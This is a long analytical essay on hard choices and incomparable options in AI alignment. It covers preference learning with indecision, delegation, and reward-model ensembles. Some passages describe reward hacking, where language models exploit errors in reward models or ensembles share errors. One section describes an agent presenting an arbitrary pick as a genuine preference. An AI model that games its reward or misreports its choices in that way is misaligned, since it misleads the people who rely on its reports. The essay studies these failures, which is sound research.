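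In a second set of simulations, people could report indecision. In one typical setting, the error in the weights (on a scale that runs up to 2) fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. A learner that discarded undecided answers, which Drago and colleagues describe as common practice, still had an error of 0.34 after 100. A learner that forced a choice on every question had an error of 0.16, even when people answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. It did best only in the most extreme setting, where people were undecided about almost everything.

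Reports of indecision are useful because they limit a person's weights from above and below. If somebody chooses A over B, the learner can infer only that her weight on the first objective is probably above 0.5. If she can't decide, the learner can infer that her weights roughly balance the two options, which rules out high and low values.

These results assume that people report indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision too often to save effort, and that the benefit could be smaller if the learner chose its questions less carefully. They have some evidence that people notice their own indecision. They examined 20 interviews from an earlier study of kidney allocation, each covering three choices, and looked for signs such as hedging, going back and forth and discomfort with choosing. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and in 8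 they found signs on two or more choices. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." In other studies they cite, people often used an indecision option when they had one.

### Whether people can tell conflict from indifference

Wang doubts that an extra answer would solve the unreliability problem. To label hard choices correctly, respondents would need to distinguish incomparability from both indifference and uncertainty, and he thinks few people have done the careful conceptual work this takes. Training enough people would be impractical, and relying on a few experts would be unrepresentative and undemocratic.

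The simulations suggest that respondents may not need to make all of these distinctions. Flanigan and Si compared a learner that received separate reports of conflict and indifference with one that received only a general report of indecision, and the two performed almost identically. A likely reason is that the learner knew the features of every candidate, so it could infer why a person was undecided. She is probably conflicted if the two candidates differ greatly, and probably indifferent if they hardly differ.

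This answers part of Wang's objection, but only where the relevant features are known. Two essays by a language model may differ in many ways, and nobody has a complete list of the features that matter to readers. The simulated people were also never uncertain about the facts. A real annotator may be undecided about two medical answers because she doesn't know which is accurate, and a learner that mistook this for a conflict of values would misjudge her weights. Annotators could instead choose "I can't decide" and then say whether more information would help, which seems easier than identifying incomparability themselves.

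Drago and colleagues propose a reward model that extends Bradley–Terry to people who can distinguish four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The model learns several utilities for each option and gives each answer a score. The scores for the two preferences depend on the total difference in utility, the score for indifference is constant, and the score for incomparability rises as the differences vary more across objectives.

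With one simple choice of settings, the model gives a 98 per cent chance that somebody finds A and B incomparable. If it uses the raw scores, it also gives a 63 per cent chance for A and C, the same mistake an ordinary Pareto filter makes. But the model learns its utilities from people's answers, so it could in principle learn each option's overall score at the two ends of the permissible range, and A beats C at both ends.

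This makes training harder. The loss function of the ordinary Bradley–Terry model is convex in the difference in utility, so along this dimension it has no false low points where training could get stuck. Drago and colleagues prove that no model with several objectives can keep this property if it treats the four answers sensibly in extreme cases. Roughly, "incomparable" has to be the most likely answer when the first option is much better on one objective and much worse on another, and also when these advantages are reversed. Halfway between these cases the options are equal, so the most likely answer has to be "equally good". The loss for "incomparable" therefore can't have a single low point.

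### What annotators do with their discretion

Another approach is to give annotators clearer instructions. *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, a forum post that applies Chang's distinction to reward models, argues against training separate models for helpfulness and harmfulness and then combining their scores. It suggests asking annotators to compare answers under one stated consideration, such as benefit to humanity. This would at least stop annotators from judging answers by different considerations, and it would work for easy cases, such as whether to refuse a request for bomb-making instructions. But two answers can be incomparable in how much they benefit humanity, and a forced choice between them would be as uninformative as before.

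Conflicts between written principles also don't show which choices are hard. Maarten Buyl and colleagues (2025) study the *discretion* that annotators have when principles conflict. Wang's objection to studies of dilemmas applies here too, because principles that favour different objectives conflict over A and C as well as over A and B. Choosing C over A departs from the principal's values, while choosing B over A does not. A developer who treats both choices as legitimate discretion will therefore accept some errors, but trying to eliminate both will impose an arbitrary answer to the hard choice between A and B.

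How annotators use their discretion over A and B still affects the reward model. If most of them happen to favour the first objective in such cases, the model will learn that that objective matters more and will apply this to millions of choices the annotators never saw, even though no individual annotator has done anything wrong. Asking the same people about A+ and B, and recording who gave which answers, would at least show developers that the preference came from the annotators' habits.

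### Norms in place of preferences

Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align AI systems with the norms of a social role, such as a travel agent's duties to stay within the client's budget and disclose any commission. They share the worry that choices are a poor guide to people's values. Wang agrees with much of their criticism but objects to their treating incomparability as bounded rationality, since a person can understand her options perfectly and still prefer neither. The person who faces a forced choice in the assistance game is also fully rational and only looks boundedly rational to the machine.

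Wang also expects developers to keep using preference data, because it is abundant and the alternatives depend more on experts and so tend to be less democratic. He replies that norms can conflict too. For example, a travel agent should save the client money and find her an interesting holiday, but those norms don't settle whether to book Lisbon or Barcelona.

Norms therefore don't eliminate hard choices, but they may still help with them. Many roles have norms for cases that the client's wishes don't settle, such as asking her before spending her money. An agent can follow such a norm without knowing the correct weights, provided it can tell that her wishes leave the choice open. Forced-choice data do little to help it recognize these cases, because every recorded comparison has a winner.

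## When people can trust an agent that never finds a choice hard

An agent that can't tell when its principal's wishes leave a choice open may still choose well. Wang thinks people would have reason to distrust it anyway, and he calls this the *untrustworthiness problem*. If Sartre's student had found it easy to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, we would think something was wrong with him and hesitate to let him make important decisions for us. An AI agent that never finds a choice hard resembles this student.

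In the first version of his paper, *Can Machine Learning Agents Deal with Hard Choices?* (2025), Wang called the problem "alienness". He argued that such agents make people uncomfortable, and that this discomfort matters even if being less alien has no value in itself. The newer name suggests a stronger claim, because people can feel uncomfortable about a trustworthy agent.

### What an easy decision reveals

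Psychologists have studied how people judge someone for deciding quickly or slowly. They distinguish *tragic* trade-offs, between two values that people hold sacred, from *taboo* trade-offs, between a sacred value and something like money. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) found that people responded to taboo trade-offs with moral outrage. In one of its experiments, described in Overcoming Bias' *Automatic Norms*, 228 people read about a hospital director deciding whether to save a five-year-old boy who needed a liver transplant. Some read a version in which saving the boy conflicted with another sacred value, and others read one in which it conflicted with a non-sacred value.

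People can also lose trust in someone who decides slowly. According to Tetlock (2003), the longer observers think a person has considered a taboo trade-off, the more harshly they judge that person's character, even if the final choice is right. Sartre's student faced a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one, so observers would presumably have judged him more harshly for answering quickly.

These judgements seem to be about the person, not the choice. In two experiments with 1,434 participants, *The Effects of Decision Time on Perceptions of Decisions and Decision Makers* found that decision time changed how people rated the decision-maker's character but not how they rated the decision. This fits Wang's example, since people would be suspicious of the student whichever option he chose.

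Suspicion of an agent that never finds a choice hard can be mistaken. Hanselmann and Tanner propose in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making* that moral values sometimes make decisions easier, because people refuse to trade what they hold sacred for anything else. A student who was a committed pacifist might have stayed at home without hesitating, and his friends would have had no reason to think less of him.

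Deciding easily is a good reason to distrust somebody when it shows that they have ignored something important. A student who left his mother without a second thought may not have cared about her, and he might be equally careless with other people's interests. But an agent that uses a weighted sum decides easily even when it takes every objective into account, so its ease is very weak evidence that it has ignored anything.

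An agent that gives the first objective a weight of 0.55 and one that gives it a weight of 1, and so ignores the second objective, both choose A over B immediately. When choosing between A and C, the first agent still takes A (5.75 against 5.4), but the second takes C (9 against 8). The principal finds A and B incomparable but clearly prefers A to C. She should therefore use choices that she finds easy to test whether an agent is ignoring something she cares about.

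Wang suggests that better explanations, perhaps from language models, could reduce people's discomfort. That is another reason to be wary of the feeling, because the agent that ignores the second objective could describe at length how hard the decision was, and people might then trust it more even though it would still choose C.

Wang considers another reason for distrust, drawn from Tenenbaum. Perhaps an agent should make important choices for the right reasons, and it cannot do so if it does not appreciate that a choice is hard. Wang has some sympathy for this view but gives it little weight, because appreciating a hard choice is difficult to explain without referring to human experience, and because he thinks people need automated decisions anyway.

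### How acceptable choices can still do harm

In a single choice, an agent with a permissible weight never goes against its principal's preferences. Offered A, A+, B and C, the agent takes either A+ or B, and the principal could reasonably have picked either herself. But delegation can still cause harm in at least four ways.

**The weight may be outside the permissible range.** At a weight of 0.7, the agent chooses C over A. Each increase of 0.01 moves the comparison 0.03 points in C's favour, so an agent whose weight is 0.1 too high can lose at most 0.3 points on this pair, judged at the nearest permissible weight, and actually loses 0.2. An agent slightly outside the range will make few mistakes, all small by that measure, but a weight far outside it is much more dangerous. The ability to recognise hard choices won't help an agent that has the wrong range.

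**The agent may apply the same weight to many cases.** Suppose it makes 1,000 decisions between A and B, and the two objectives benefit different groups of people. With a weight of 0.55 it always chooses A, so the groups receive 8,000 and 3,000 points. If 1,000 officials made the decisions instead and half of them chose each option, the groups would receive 6,000 and 5,000. Neither result is better at every permissible weight, so a principal who cares only about the totals has no reason to object. A principal who also dislikes large gaps between groups would prefer the second result. In that case the agent's fault is that it lacks one of her objectives, and it would still lack that objective if it recognised hard choices.

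Using one weight everywhere also prevents some bad combinations of choices. Suppose one office chooses between A and B, and another between A+ and B. If the first picks A and the second picks B, their combined score is (12, 10). If they had picked B and A+ instead, it would have been (12.5, 10), which is better on the first objective and equal on the second. Offices that toss coins end up with the worse combination a quarter of the time, while an agent that uses the same weight for both choices never does.

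**The agent may present a pick as a preference.** At a weight of 0.45, it scores B 0.4 points above A. If B is Barcelona and A is Lisbon, it may tell the traveller that Barcelona is better. Suppose she has promised her sister that they will go to Lisbon unless Barcelona is clearly better. Barcelona was an acceptable choice, but the agent's report was false, and she breaks her promise because of it. Similarly, a patient who hears that another candidate was the better recipient for a liver has less reason to question the allocation policy than one who hears that both were acceptable and a distance penalty decided between them. Wang's argument is strongest here, because an agent has to recognise a hard choice to report it.

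**The decision may belong to somebody else.** A patient might find a longer life with harsh treatment incomparable with a shorter, more comfortable one. A medical system that picks for her won't choose something she considers worse, but it has made a decision that she was entitled to make. Wang thinks that people remake themselves by resolving hard choices, which the student couldn't have done if somebody else had made the choice.

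But a right to decide doesn't depend on whether the choice is hard. The patient may refuse even a treatment that is clearly better for her. An agent that referred only hard choices to her would miss such cases, so it also needs to know which decisions are hers.

### When delegating is better than deciding alone

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when a principal should delegate to an agent whose beliefs, values and available options may differ from hers. Their strictest condition is that she should never expect to do better by choosing for herself. For every set of options *S* and every option *a* in *S*,

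E[*u*(the agent's choice from *S*)] ≥ E[*u*(*a*)],

where *u* is her utility function and the expectations use her own beliefs.

Kevin Dorst and colleagues proved that, if the agent shares her utility function, this holds exactly when she *totally trusts* its beliefs. That means that, for any quantity and any number *t*, if she learned that the agent expected the quantity to be at least *t*, she would expect this too.

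If the agent's values may differ from hers, the condition is that it must agree with all her strict preferences. More exactly, suppose she learns the agent's beliefs and values. Whenever she would then strictly prefer one option to another, the agent must strictly prefer it as well. The main step of the proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose she thinks the agent might be of a kind that would choose *b* when she, knowing this, would prefer *a*.
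2. Construct two plans. They give the same result if the agent is of any other kind, but if it is of this kind, one gives *a* and the other gives *b*.
3. An agent of this kind chooses the plan that gives *b*, and for any other kind the choice makes no difference.
4. She therefore expects to do better by choosing the plan that gives *a* herself, so she shouldn't delegate this decision.

The proof assumes that such composite plans are available and that the agent knows its own beliefs and values. It also assumes that an agent indifferent between two options might choose either.

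Few real agents could satisfy this condition, but a principal who delegates only some kinds of decision needs much less. In one of the paper's examples, a principal thinks that rain is 50 per cent likely, and she will be offered a bet that pays 1 − *x* if it rains and costs her *x* if it doesn't. The agent will estimate the chance of rain at either 60 or 40 per cent. She thinks these estimates are far too cautious, because she is sure that it will rain if the estimate is 60 and stay dry if it is 40. She therefore expects to do at least as well by delegating as by deciding alone, whatever the value of *x*. Yet if *x* is 0.9 and the agent's estimate is 60 per cent, the agent will refuse a bet that she would accept if she knew the estimate.

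When the principal doesn't know which decisions will come up, Herrmann and colleagues compare the average loss from her mistakes with the average loss from the agent's, weighting each decision by how likely it is. She should delegate if the agent's average loss is no greater than hers.

In their example, Alice can open a box containing −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability. When she decides for herself, she always opens it and receives 2 on average. Bob sees one of the payoffs that are not in the box before he decides. If he shared her values, delegating to him would give her about 2.33 on average. But he is equally likely to value opening the box at 4 more or 3 less than she does. Delegating then gives her only about 1.92, because she loses slightly more from his misalignment than she gains from his information.

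The agent's *reach*, the options available to it, can also outweigh misalignment. If Bob's worst option is better for Alice than her own best option, she should delegate to him even if he is trying to harm her.

### Delegation by a principal with a range of weights

Herrmann and colleagues assume that both parties maximise expected utility, so neither can face a hard choice. If the principal instead has a range of permissible weights, the strictest condition needs revising.

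A sensible condition for delegation is that no available option is better than delegating at every permissible weight. Requiring delegation to be at least as good as every alternative at every permissible weight would be too strict, because whichever of A and B the agent picks, the other scores higher at one end of the range. The principal couldn't meet that requirement by choosing for herself either.

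Delegation is easier to justify when the principal accepts a range of weights. Suppose the agent shares her beliefs. If she accepts only the weight 0.5, she cannot delegate every decision even to an agent with a weight of 0.49, because it would choose B over an option scoring (8.05, 3), even though she slightly prefers that option to B. If she accepts every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, she can delegate to an agent with any fixed weight in that range.

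The weight does have to be fixed. Suppose an agent tosses a coin and uses a weight of 0.45 after heads and 0.55 after tails. It then chooses between two plans:

| Plan | After heads | After tails | Expected score at *w* = 0.4 | Expected score at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | 5.5 | 5.75 |
| Second | B | A | 5.4 | 5.6 |

After heads, the agent prefers B to A+, and after tails it prefers A to B. So it chooses the second plan either way, although the first is better at every permissible weight. The principal would do better to choose the first plan herself. Any two different weights can lead to this result for some options, so a principal who delegates every kind of decision needs an agent whose weight is permissible and constant.

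Whether to delegate can also be a hard choice. If the principal would pick B herself and the agent would pick A+, neither arrangement is better. But if the agent can find an option scoring (7.5, 6), delegating is clearly better, because that option beats both A+ and B throughout the range. All these comparisons count only outcomes, so they leave out the harm of a false report or of making a decision that belonged to someone else.

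### Whether one agent can be both coherent and aware of hard choices

Ajayi and colleagues instead think a trustworthy agent's values must be coherent and reasonable, meaning within a range that a pluralistic society can accept. If people can't tell from an agent's choice in one case what it would do in a related case, they can't trust it in situations that its developers didn't test.

An agent with incomplete preferences can meet this requirement. If it prefers A to C at every permissible weight, it will also prefer A+ to C. An agent can therefore recognise hard choices without becoming less coherent, but how it picks between incomparable options matters.

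Take the earlier ladder of seven options scoring (*x*, 3), with *x* rising from 4.4 to 11.6. The agent compares each with B, and the principal finds only the third, fourth and fifth options incomparable with it. Four agents might behave as follows:

| Agent | Reports a hard choice for | Chooses the ladder option for | Coherent | Recognises hard choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a weight of 0.45 | none | 5, 6 and 7 | yes | no |
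| Reports every trade-off as hard, then uses 0.45 | all seven | 5, 6 and 7 | yes | no |
| Reports a choice as hard when permissible weights disagree, then tosses a coin | 3, 4 and 5 | 6 and 7, and about half the time for 3, 4 and 5 | only on average | yes |
| Reports a choice as hard when permissible weights disagree, then uses 0.45 | 3, 4 and 5 | 5, 6 and 7 | yes | yes |

The last agent satisfies both demands. It reports that neither option is better and then picks by a rule that somebody can state in advance. Officials often do the same, for example when they admit that two applicants are equally deserving in different ways and give the place to whoever applied first.

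The rule has to depend on the options themselves. An agent can recognise hard choices and still protect itself from money pumps by remembering what it has turned down, but people who don't know its history can't predict what it will pick. A coherent agent can also have unreasonable values. An agent with a weight of 0.7 would pass the same test, choosing the ladder option from the third step upwards, and would still take C over A.

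### Contested standards of fairness

Goodman argues that people should not delegate some hard choices to AI, however the agent makes them. In his example of a hiring algorithm, the designers must choose between definitions of fairness to men and women. *Equal opportunity* requires the algorithm to recommend the same share of qualified men as of qualified women. *Demographic parity* requires it to recommend the same share of all men as of all women.

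Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women are qualified. If the algorithm recommends exactly the qualified candidates, it satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity. If it recommends 50 of each sex, it satisfies demographic parity, but it leaves out at least 10 qualified men and recommends at least 10 unqualified women.

This conflict doesn't by itself make the choice hard, but Goodman also argues that fairness is an *essentially contested concept*, a term he takes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie. Each side in a dispute over such a concept has respectable arguments, and no argument can settle the dispute. He contrasts this with disputes about whether vaccines cause autism, where one side is wrong.

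This makes it more plausible that several definitions are permissible, but doesn't prove it. Each side might be certain that its definition is the only correct one. They would then have a moral disagreement, but the choice would be hard only for somebody who accepts more than one definition.

Following Chang, Goodman concludes that people have to *commit* to a definition. The alternative is to *drift*, or choose an option without standing behind it. He considers drifting a serious moral failure when the stakes are high, and cites Hannah Arendt on people who went along with the Nazis without conviction. He therefore thinks delegating such choices to AI is both impossible and unconscionable.

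A program can select one definition from a list, so "impossible" is too strong unless choosing requires commitment. The moral objection is more convincing, but it also applies to engineers who drift by adopting their software's default definition. Goodman suspects that research on algorithmic fairness has had little effect because organisations are reluctant to commit to a definition without legislation.

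His conclusion also allows a lot of automation. He accepts that people can commit to a conception of fairness and then build it into an AI system. That system could assess thousands of candidates without ever finding a choice hard. He argues against letting the system decide what fairness means.

### Why people accepted older algorithms

Wang criticises Chang for assuming that machines must recognise hard choices if they are to make decisions for people. Wang points out that people have long been content with older programs that never recognised any. This point also weakens Wang's own argument. If an agent were untrustworthy simply because it never found a choice hard, people should have distrusted those programs too.

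His answer that the older programs had a narrower scope is a good one, because a narrow scope makes most of the harms described above easier to prevent. A formula for allocating livers compares a few known attributes, so experts can check whether its weights are acceptable. The allocation authority can set the weights, publish them and explain that they settle cases in which neither candidate has a better claim, so the formula doesn't need to identify those cases.

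A general agent will meet trade-offs that nobody anticipated, so nobody will have checked a weight for them or decided who should set it. If the agent runs on a language model, it may not have an explicit weight to publish. Recognising hard choices is more valuable in such an agent, because it could then notice when it was about to settle a question without authorisation.

People accepted older programs, but that is also limited evidence that they should have. If a program denied someone a loan, that person may never have learned that it had weighed one objective against another, and so had no chance to object.

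## Detecting incomparable options and deciding who settles them

An agent can ask for authorisation only if it notices that its principal's wishes leave a choice open. Wang suggests that it could notice this by using several sets of weights instead of one. He reports no test of this philosophical proposal, but researchers have built similar systems for another purpose, and their results show where it might go wrong. An agent that detects a hard choice still needs a way to settle it. It can hand the choice to a person, pick at random or try to form a preference of its own.

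### A jury of reward models

Hájek and Rabinowicz compare a person's permissible orderings to the members of a jury. Wang builds the jury into the agent:

1. The designer gives the agent several reward models. They score the same objectives, but each uses a slightly different set of permissible weights.
2. Each model says which of two options it ranks higher, or that the two are equal.
3. If all the models rank the same option higher, the agent prefers it.
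4. If all of them report equality, the agent is indifferent.
5. If they conflict, the agent reports a hard choice.

With three models at weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the numerical example gives these results:

| Pair | Model at 0.4 | Model at 0.5 | Model at 0.6 | Agent's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B (5.8 to 5.0) | equal (5.5) | A (6.0 to 5.2) | hard choice |
| A+ or B | B (5.8 to 5.2) | A+ (5.75 to 5.5) | A+ (6.3 to 5.2) | hard choice |
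| B or C | B (5.8 to 4.2) | B (5.5 to 5.0) | C (5.8 to 5.2) | hard choice |
| A or C | A (5.0 to 4.2) | A (5.5 to 5.0) | A (6.0 to 5.8) | prefers A |
| (10.5, 3) or B | (10.5, 3) (6.0 to 5.8) | (10.5, 3) (6.75 to 5.5) | (10.5, 3) (7.5 to 5.2) | prefers (10.5, 3) |

Improving A to A+ doesn't change the report, so A and B pass the small improvement test. An improvement to (10.5, 3) is large enough to bring the last dissenting model into agreement with the others.

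Most ensembles in machine learning instead combine their members' answers, often by a vote, to get a single answer more accurate than any one member's. A majority vote here would choose A+ over B and B over C, by two to one each time, and nobody would learn about the dissent.

The jury has to include the extremes of the permissible range. Models at 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55 would all rank an option scoring (9.8, 3) above B, but at 0.4 B is slightly better (5.8 against 5.72). For weighted sums of two objectives, the models at 0.4 and 0.6 are enough, so the one at 0.5 never changes the report.

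The design handles indifference poorly. Two options can tie at two different weights only if they have the same score on both objectives. So an agent with this jury could never be indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges, as one of Wang's shoppers is. Models that learn their scores will also almost never produce an exact tie, so the designer needs to set a margin and treat any smaller difference as a tie. A margin of 0.35 would make the agent indifferent between A and A+, because their scores differ by only 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 in the three models.

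Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, expect detection to be much harder than this. They point out that parity is not transitive. Michelangelo may be on a par with Mozart, and Mozart with a slightly more creative Michelangelo, but the two Michelangelos are not on a par. They infer that a learning system would need training data about pairs of items, which would make the dataset hugely complex. The jury doesn't need data about pairs, because it can compare any two options by applying a few sets of weights to each option's scores.

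Their other warning, that measurable quantities can be a poor guide to value, also applies to the jury. A tenth car is worth much less to its owner than the first, and a machine may be worthless without one of its parts. If every model in the jury scores cars by counting them, the models will agree on a wrong answer.

### Who sets the range

Extending the range to 0.7 would make A and C a hard choice too, because C scores higher at that weight. If the range covered every weight from 0 to 1, every pair of Pareto-optimal options would be a hard choice for the agent, and with a single weight none would be. Wang says that the models should reflect the permissible trade-offs, but doesn't say who should decide which trade-offs are permissible.

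Setting a range is easier to defend than setting an exact weight, but it still gives the designer a lot of control, because the range determines which questions reach another person. A company that wanted few interruptions could give its agent models with weights of 0.48 and 0.49. The agent would then report that B is better than A, and its users would think it had checked whether the answer depends on the weight.

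The agent could instead learn the range from people who are allowed to answer that two options are incomparable. Drago and colleagues propose a reward model that learns several utilities from such answers. Standard multi-objective methods can then use these utilities. But finding the smallest number of utilities that reproduces a given set of preferences with incomparable options is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case. A learner can use more utilities than it needs, but this makes it harder for people to see what each one represents.

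### Telling a real conflict from an error

The models in the table use each option's exact scores. Real reward models estimate them, so two models may disagree because one estimate is wrong. If the model at 0.6 overestimates C by 0.3, it ranks C above A (6.1 to 6.0), and the agent reports a hard choice even though the principal has a clear preference.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, show how often this could happen. They tested whether ensembles of reward models prevent *reward hacking*, in which a language model earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model. At each of three sizes, they trained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each copy. The 25 reward models for a task all learned from the same data, so none was meant to represent a different trade-off.

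The reward models were about equally accurate on new examples similar to the training data. The largest ones averaged 71.4 per cent on summaries of forum posts, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. But when two reward models from different copies each chose the best of 16 outputs, they picked different ones more than half the time. This happened at every model size, for both summaries and replies to users.

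An agent that treated all such disagreements as conflicts between values would constantly report hard choices. Some of the outputs may have been incomparable, and many were probably close in quality, but the models disagreed because they had different random seeds. Disagreement also increased when Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model to score well on one of the reward models, because the language model's outputs became less like the original data. So the agent would report more hard choices in unfamiliar situations, even if the values conflicted no more than before.

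Models in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong score. In one of their examples, every member of an ensemble gave a good score to a long reply that did not answer the question. Suppose the option in the table that all three models score as (10.5, 3) should be scored (9, 3). All three rank it above B, but with the correct scores the model at 0.4 would rank B higher (5.8 to 5.4), and the agent should have reported a hard choice.

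Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores of a group of judges cannot reveal an error that every judge shares. If every judge overrates an answer by 2 points, their scores match those that accurate judges would give to an answer 2 points better.

They also show that disagreement and error can move in opposite directions. Suppose each of five judges makes an error with two independent parts, one that all the judges share and one of its own. The shared part survives averaging in full, while the variance of the individual parts shrinks to a fifth. Disagreement reflects only the individual parts:

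| Variance of the shared error | Variance of each judge's own error | Variance of the average's error | Expected disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The judges in the second row disagree five times as much, but their average is much more accurate.

Afrin and Shihab conclude that an outside check is necessary, such as an exact test of whether an answer is correct. An agent can check a flight's price this way, but not whether price deserves a weight of 0.45. A designer should therefore estimate the scores separately from the weights, for example by training several models for each objective and applying the range of weights afterwards. If the models for one objective disagree about an option's score, the agent lacks information. If the models for each objective agree but the ranking still depends on the weights, the objectives conflict.

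*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) similarly measures disagreement between an agent's own value estimates separately from disagreement between human annotators. But it treats the annotators' ratings as noisy samples of a single reward, and people may disagree because they have different firm views. The measure of annotator disagreement therefore doesn't show that anyone finds the options incomparable.

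The models for each objective also need to make different mistakes, and changing the random seed may not be enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two language-model judges that differed only in their training seed. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, while the average between different models was 0.24. Adding the second judge increased the effective size of the ensemble by only 0.11. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that ensembles were more robust when their members came from separately trained base models.

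### What an ensemble costs

Wang expects his solution to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model. The extra expense comes almost entirely from estimating a separate score for each objective. Once an agent has those scores, applying another set of weights takes only a few multiplications.

In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten separate reward models built on Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model, take up roughly 90 GB of storage. Ten that share one network and differ only in a final layer need about 9.34 GB, the same as one complete model. But models that share a network will probably have more errors in common, so the smaller ensemble is likely to be worse at catching them.

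### Entropy and perplexity

Most agents already produce a signal that takes less computation. *Policy entropy* applies the formula behind the Neutrality score to the probabilities an agent gives its available actions, so it is high when the agent spreads its probability evenly. *Perplexity*, a related measure for language models, is the number of equally likely next words that would leave the model as uncertain as it is. If the model splits its probability evenly between two words, its perplexity is 2, and if the split is 90 to 10, its perplexity is about 1.4. A high value on either measure could suggest a hard choice.

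But as Wang objects, ties and missing information also produce high entropy. Low entropy is no more informative, since an agent with a fixed weight of 0.45 always chooses B over A and so has zero entropy, even though its principal finds the choice hard. Training can also change the entropy directly. The models that learned to randomise over the length of their runs scored almost 1 because their reward favoured randomising.

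Another problem with perplexity is that it depends on wording. A model that is certain to recommend Lisbon may still split its probability between "Lisbon" and "I'd" as the first word.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) tested a related idea on two sets of images that several people had labelled. A single model's uncertainty correlated with the amount of disagreement among people at only 0.24 to 0.55, and using disagreement between models improved the correlation modestly. Disagreeing about what an image shows differs from finding two options incomparable. Still, a designer who wants to use a model's uncertainty as a sign that people would find a choice hard would first have to show that it works for values.

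Entropy could still be useful if the designer combined it with the small improvement test and checked that further information doesn't break the deadlock.

### Robust optimisation

*Robust optimisation* also uses a range of weights. It usually chooses the option with the best worst-case score. Wang says it differs from his ensemble by using a continuous range instead of a set of exact weights, and by assuming that one weight is correct but unknown, whereas the ensemble assumes that none is correct.

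The first difference hardly matters for a weighted sum, because the ends of the range determine every comparison. The second affects what the agent should do. If one weight is correct, guarding against the worst case is reasonable, but finding out that weight is better.

Given weights from 0.4 to 0.6, a robust optimiser chooses B over A because B's lowest score is 5.2 and A's is 5.0. If A's first score rises to 8.6, its lowest score becomes 5.24 and the optimiser switches to A. So robust optimisation again ranks every pair, and A and B fail the small improvement test. The optimiser initially chooses B only because B's score depends less on the weight, which is no reason to prefer B if every weight in the range is equally acceptable.

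The same rule is popular as a defence against reward hacking. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining reward models: taking the average score, the lowest score, or the average with a penalty for disagreement. Using the lowest score or penalising disagreement is a sensible precaution when disagreement means that some model is probably wrong. But when the models represent different permissible weights, either method gives the agent a preference that its principal doesn't have.

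Taking the lowest score also requires the models to use a common scale. Eisenstein and colleagues note that if a reward model is trained on comparisons, adding a constant to all its scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. They therefore had to modify the training to make the lowest or median score meaningful. Wang's rule doesn't need a common scale because it compares the options separately within each model's scores. If 10 were added to every score from the model at 0.4, that model would still rank B above A.

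Wang thinks designers could adapt the methods of robust optimisation for his purpose. One way is to find the worst-case difference between two options instead of the worst score of each. A+ is at least 0.2 points better than A at every permissible weight, so the agent prefers it. A and B can each be as much as 0.8 points worse than the other, depending on the weights, so that choice is hard. With many objectives, an agent could calculate these differences by linear programming, a standard technique, without building a separate model for every combination of weights.

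### Handing the choice to a person

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang accepts that machines will make many decisions for people, and she wants them to recognise the hard ones. According to Wang, Chang proposes that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input.

Her argument depends on when it is acceptable to toss a coin. She thinks that, as far as the relation between the options goes, it is always acceptable when an agent is uncertain, when the options cannot be compared at all, or when the difficulty comes from a vague word. It is never acceptable when the options are on a par. A machine could toss a coin in the first three cases, but in the fourth somebody has to commit to an option, and she thinks this should be a person.

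Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project in which Chang and a team of engineers are turning this into a framework for AI design, using simplified models. In their main example, recruitment, the system assesses candidates on criteria people have given it, and when two candidates are on a par, it refers them to the hiring committee. The committee decides which values matter most in this case, and its decision affects both who gets the job and how the system treats later candidates. The team is also developing an app that identifies hard choices in a user's own life, explains the values at stake and asks what the user is willing to commit to.

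The best argument for this approach is that the committee sees the actual candidates before it decides how to weigh their qualities. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang describes the more usual method as one in which designers assign weights, sample the outputs and adjust the weights until the results are acceptable. Those weights then apply to candidates whom nobody had in mind when setting them.

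One way to apply the committee's answer to later choices is to narrow the range of permissible weights. Suppose the committee chooses A over B because it decides that the first objective matters more than the second. The range narrows to weights above 0.5 and up to 0.6. From then on, the system prefers A+ to B without asking, but it still refers the choice between B and C to the committee.

The system should not do this if the committee chose A only because it had to choose someone, since that would turn an arbitrary pick into a policy. If the committee then picks B over C just as arbitrarily, the range shrinks to between 0.5 and about 0.545, and after a few more cases the system will hardly ever ask. The system therefore needs to ask whether the committee is endorsing a general priority or just filling a post.

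The system also has to decide which options to show. Suppose the options are A, B, C and D, a balanced option scoring (5.5, 5). If the system shows the committee only the top-scoring option under each of its reward models, it will leave out D, because at every weight either A or B scores higher. If it leaves out an option only when a single other option is better at every permissible weight, it removes C and keeps D. A committee that values all-round candidates would probably want to see D.

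The main objection to human involvement is that many decisions are too fast or too frequent. Wang gives the example of a car that would have to keep handing control back to its driver. Even when decisions are slower, an agent that makes 1,000 a day and finds 5 per cent of them hard will send somebody 50 questions. At five minutes each, they will take more than four hours, and the person may start approving whatever comes first on the list. Waiting can also do harm. A donated liver, for example, deteriorates while a committee deliberates.

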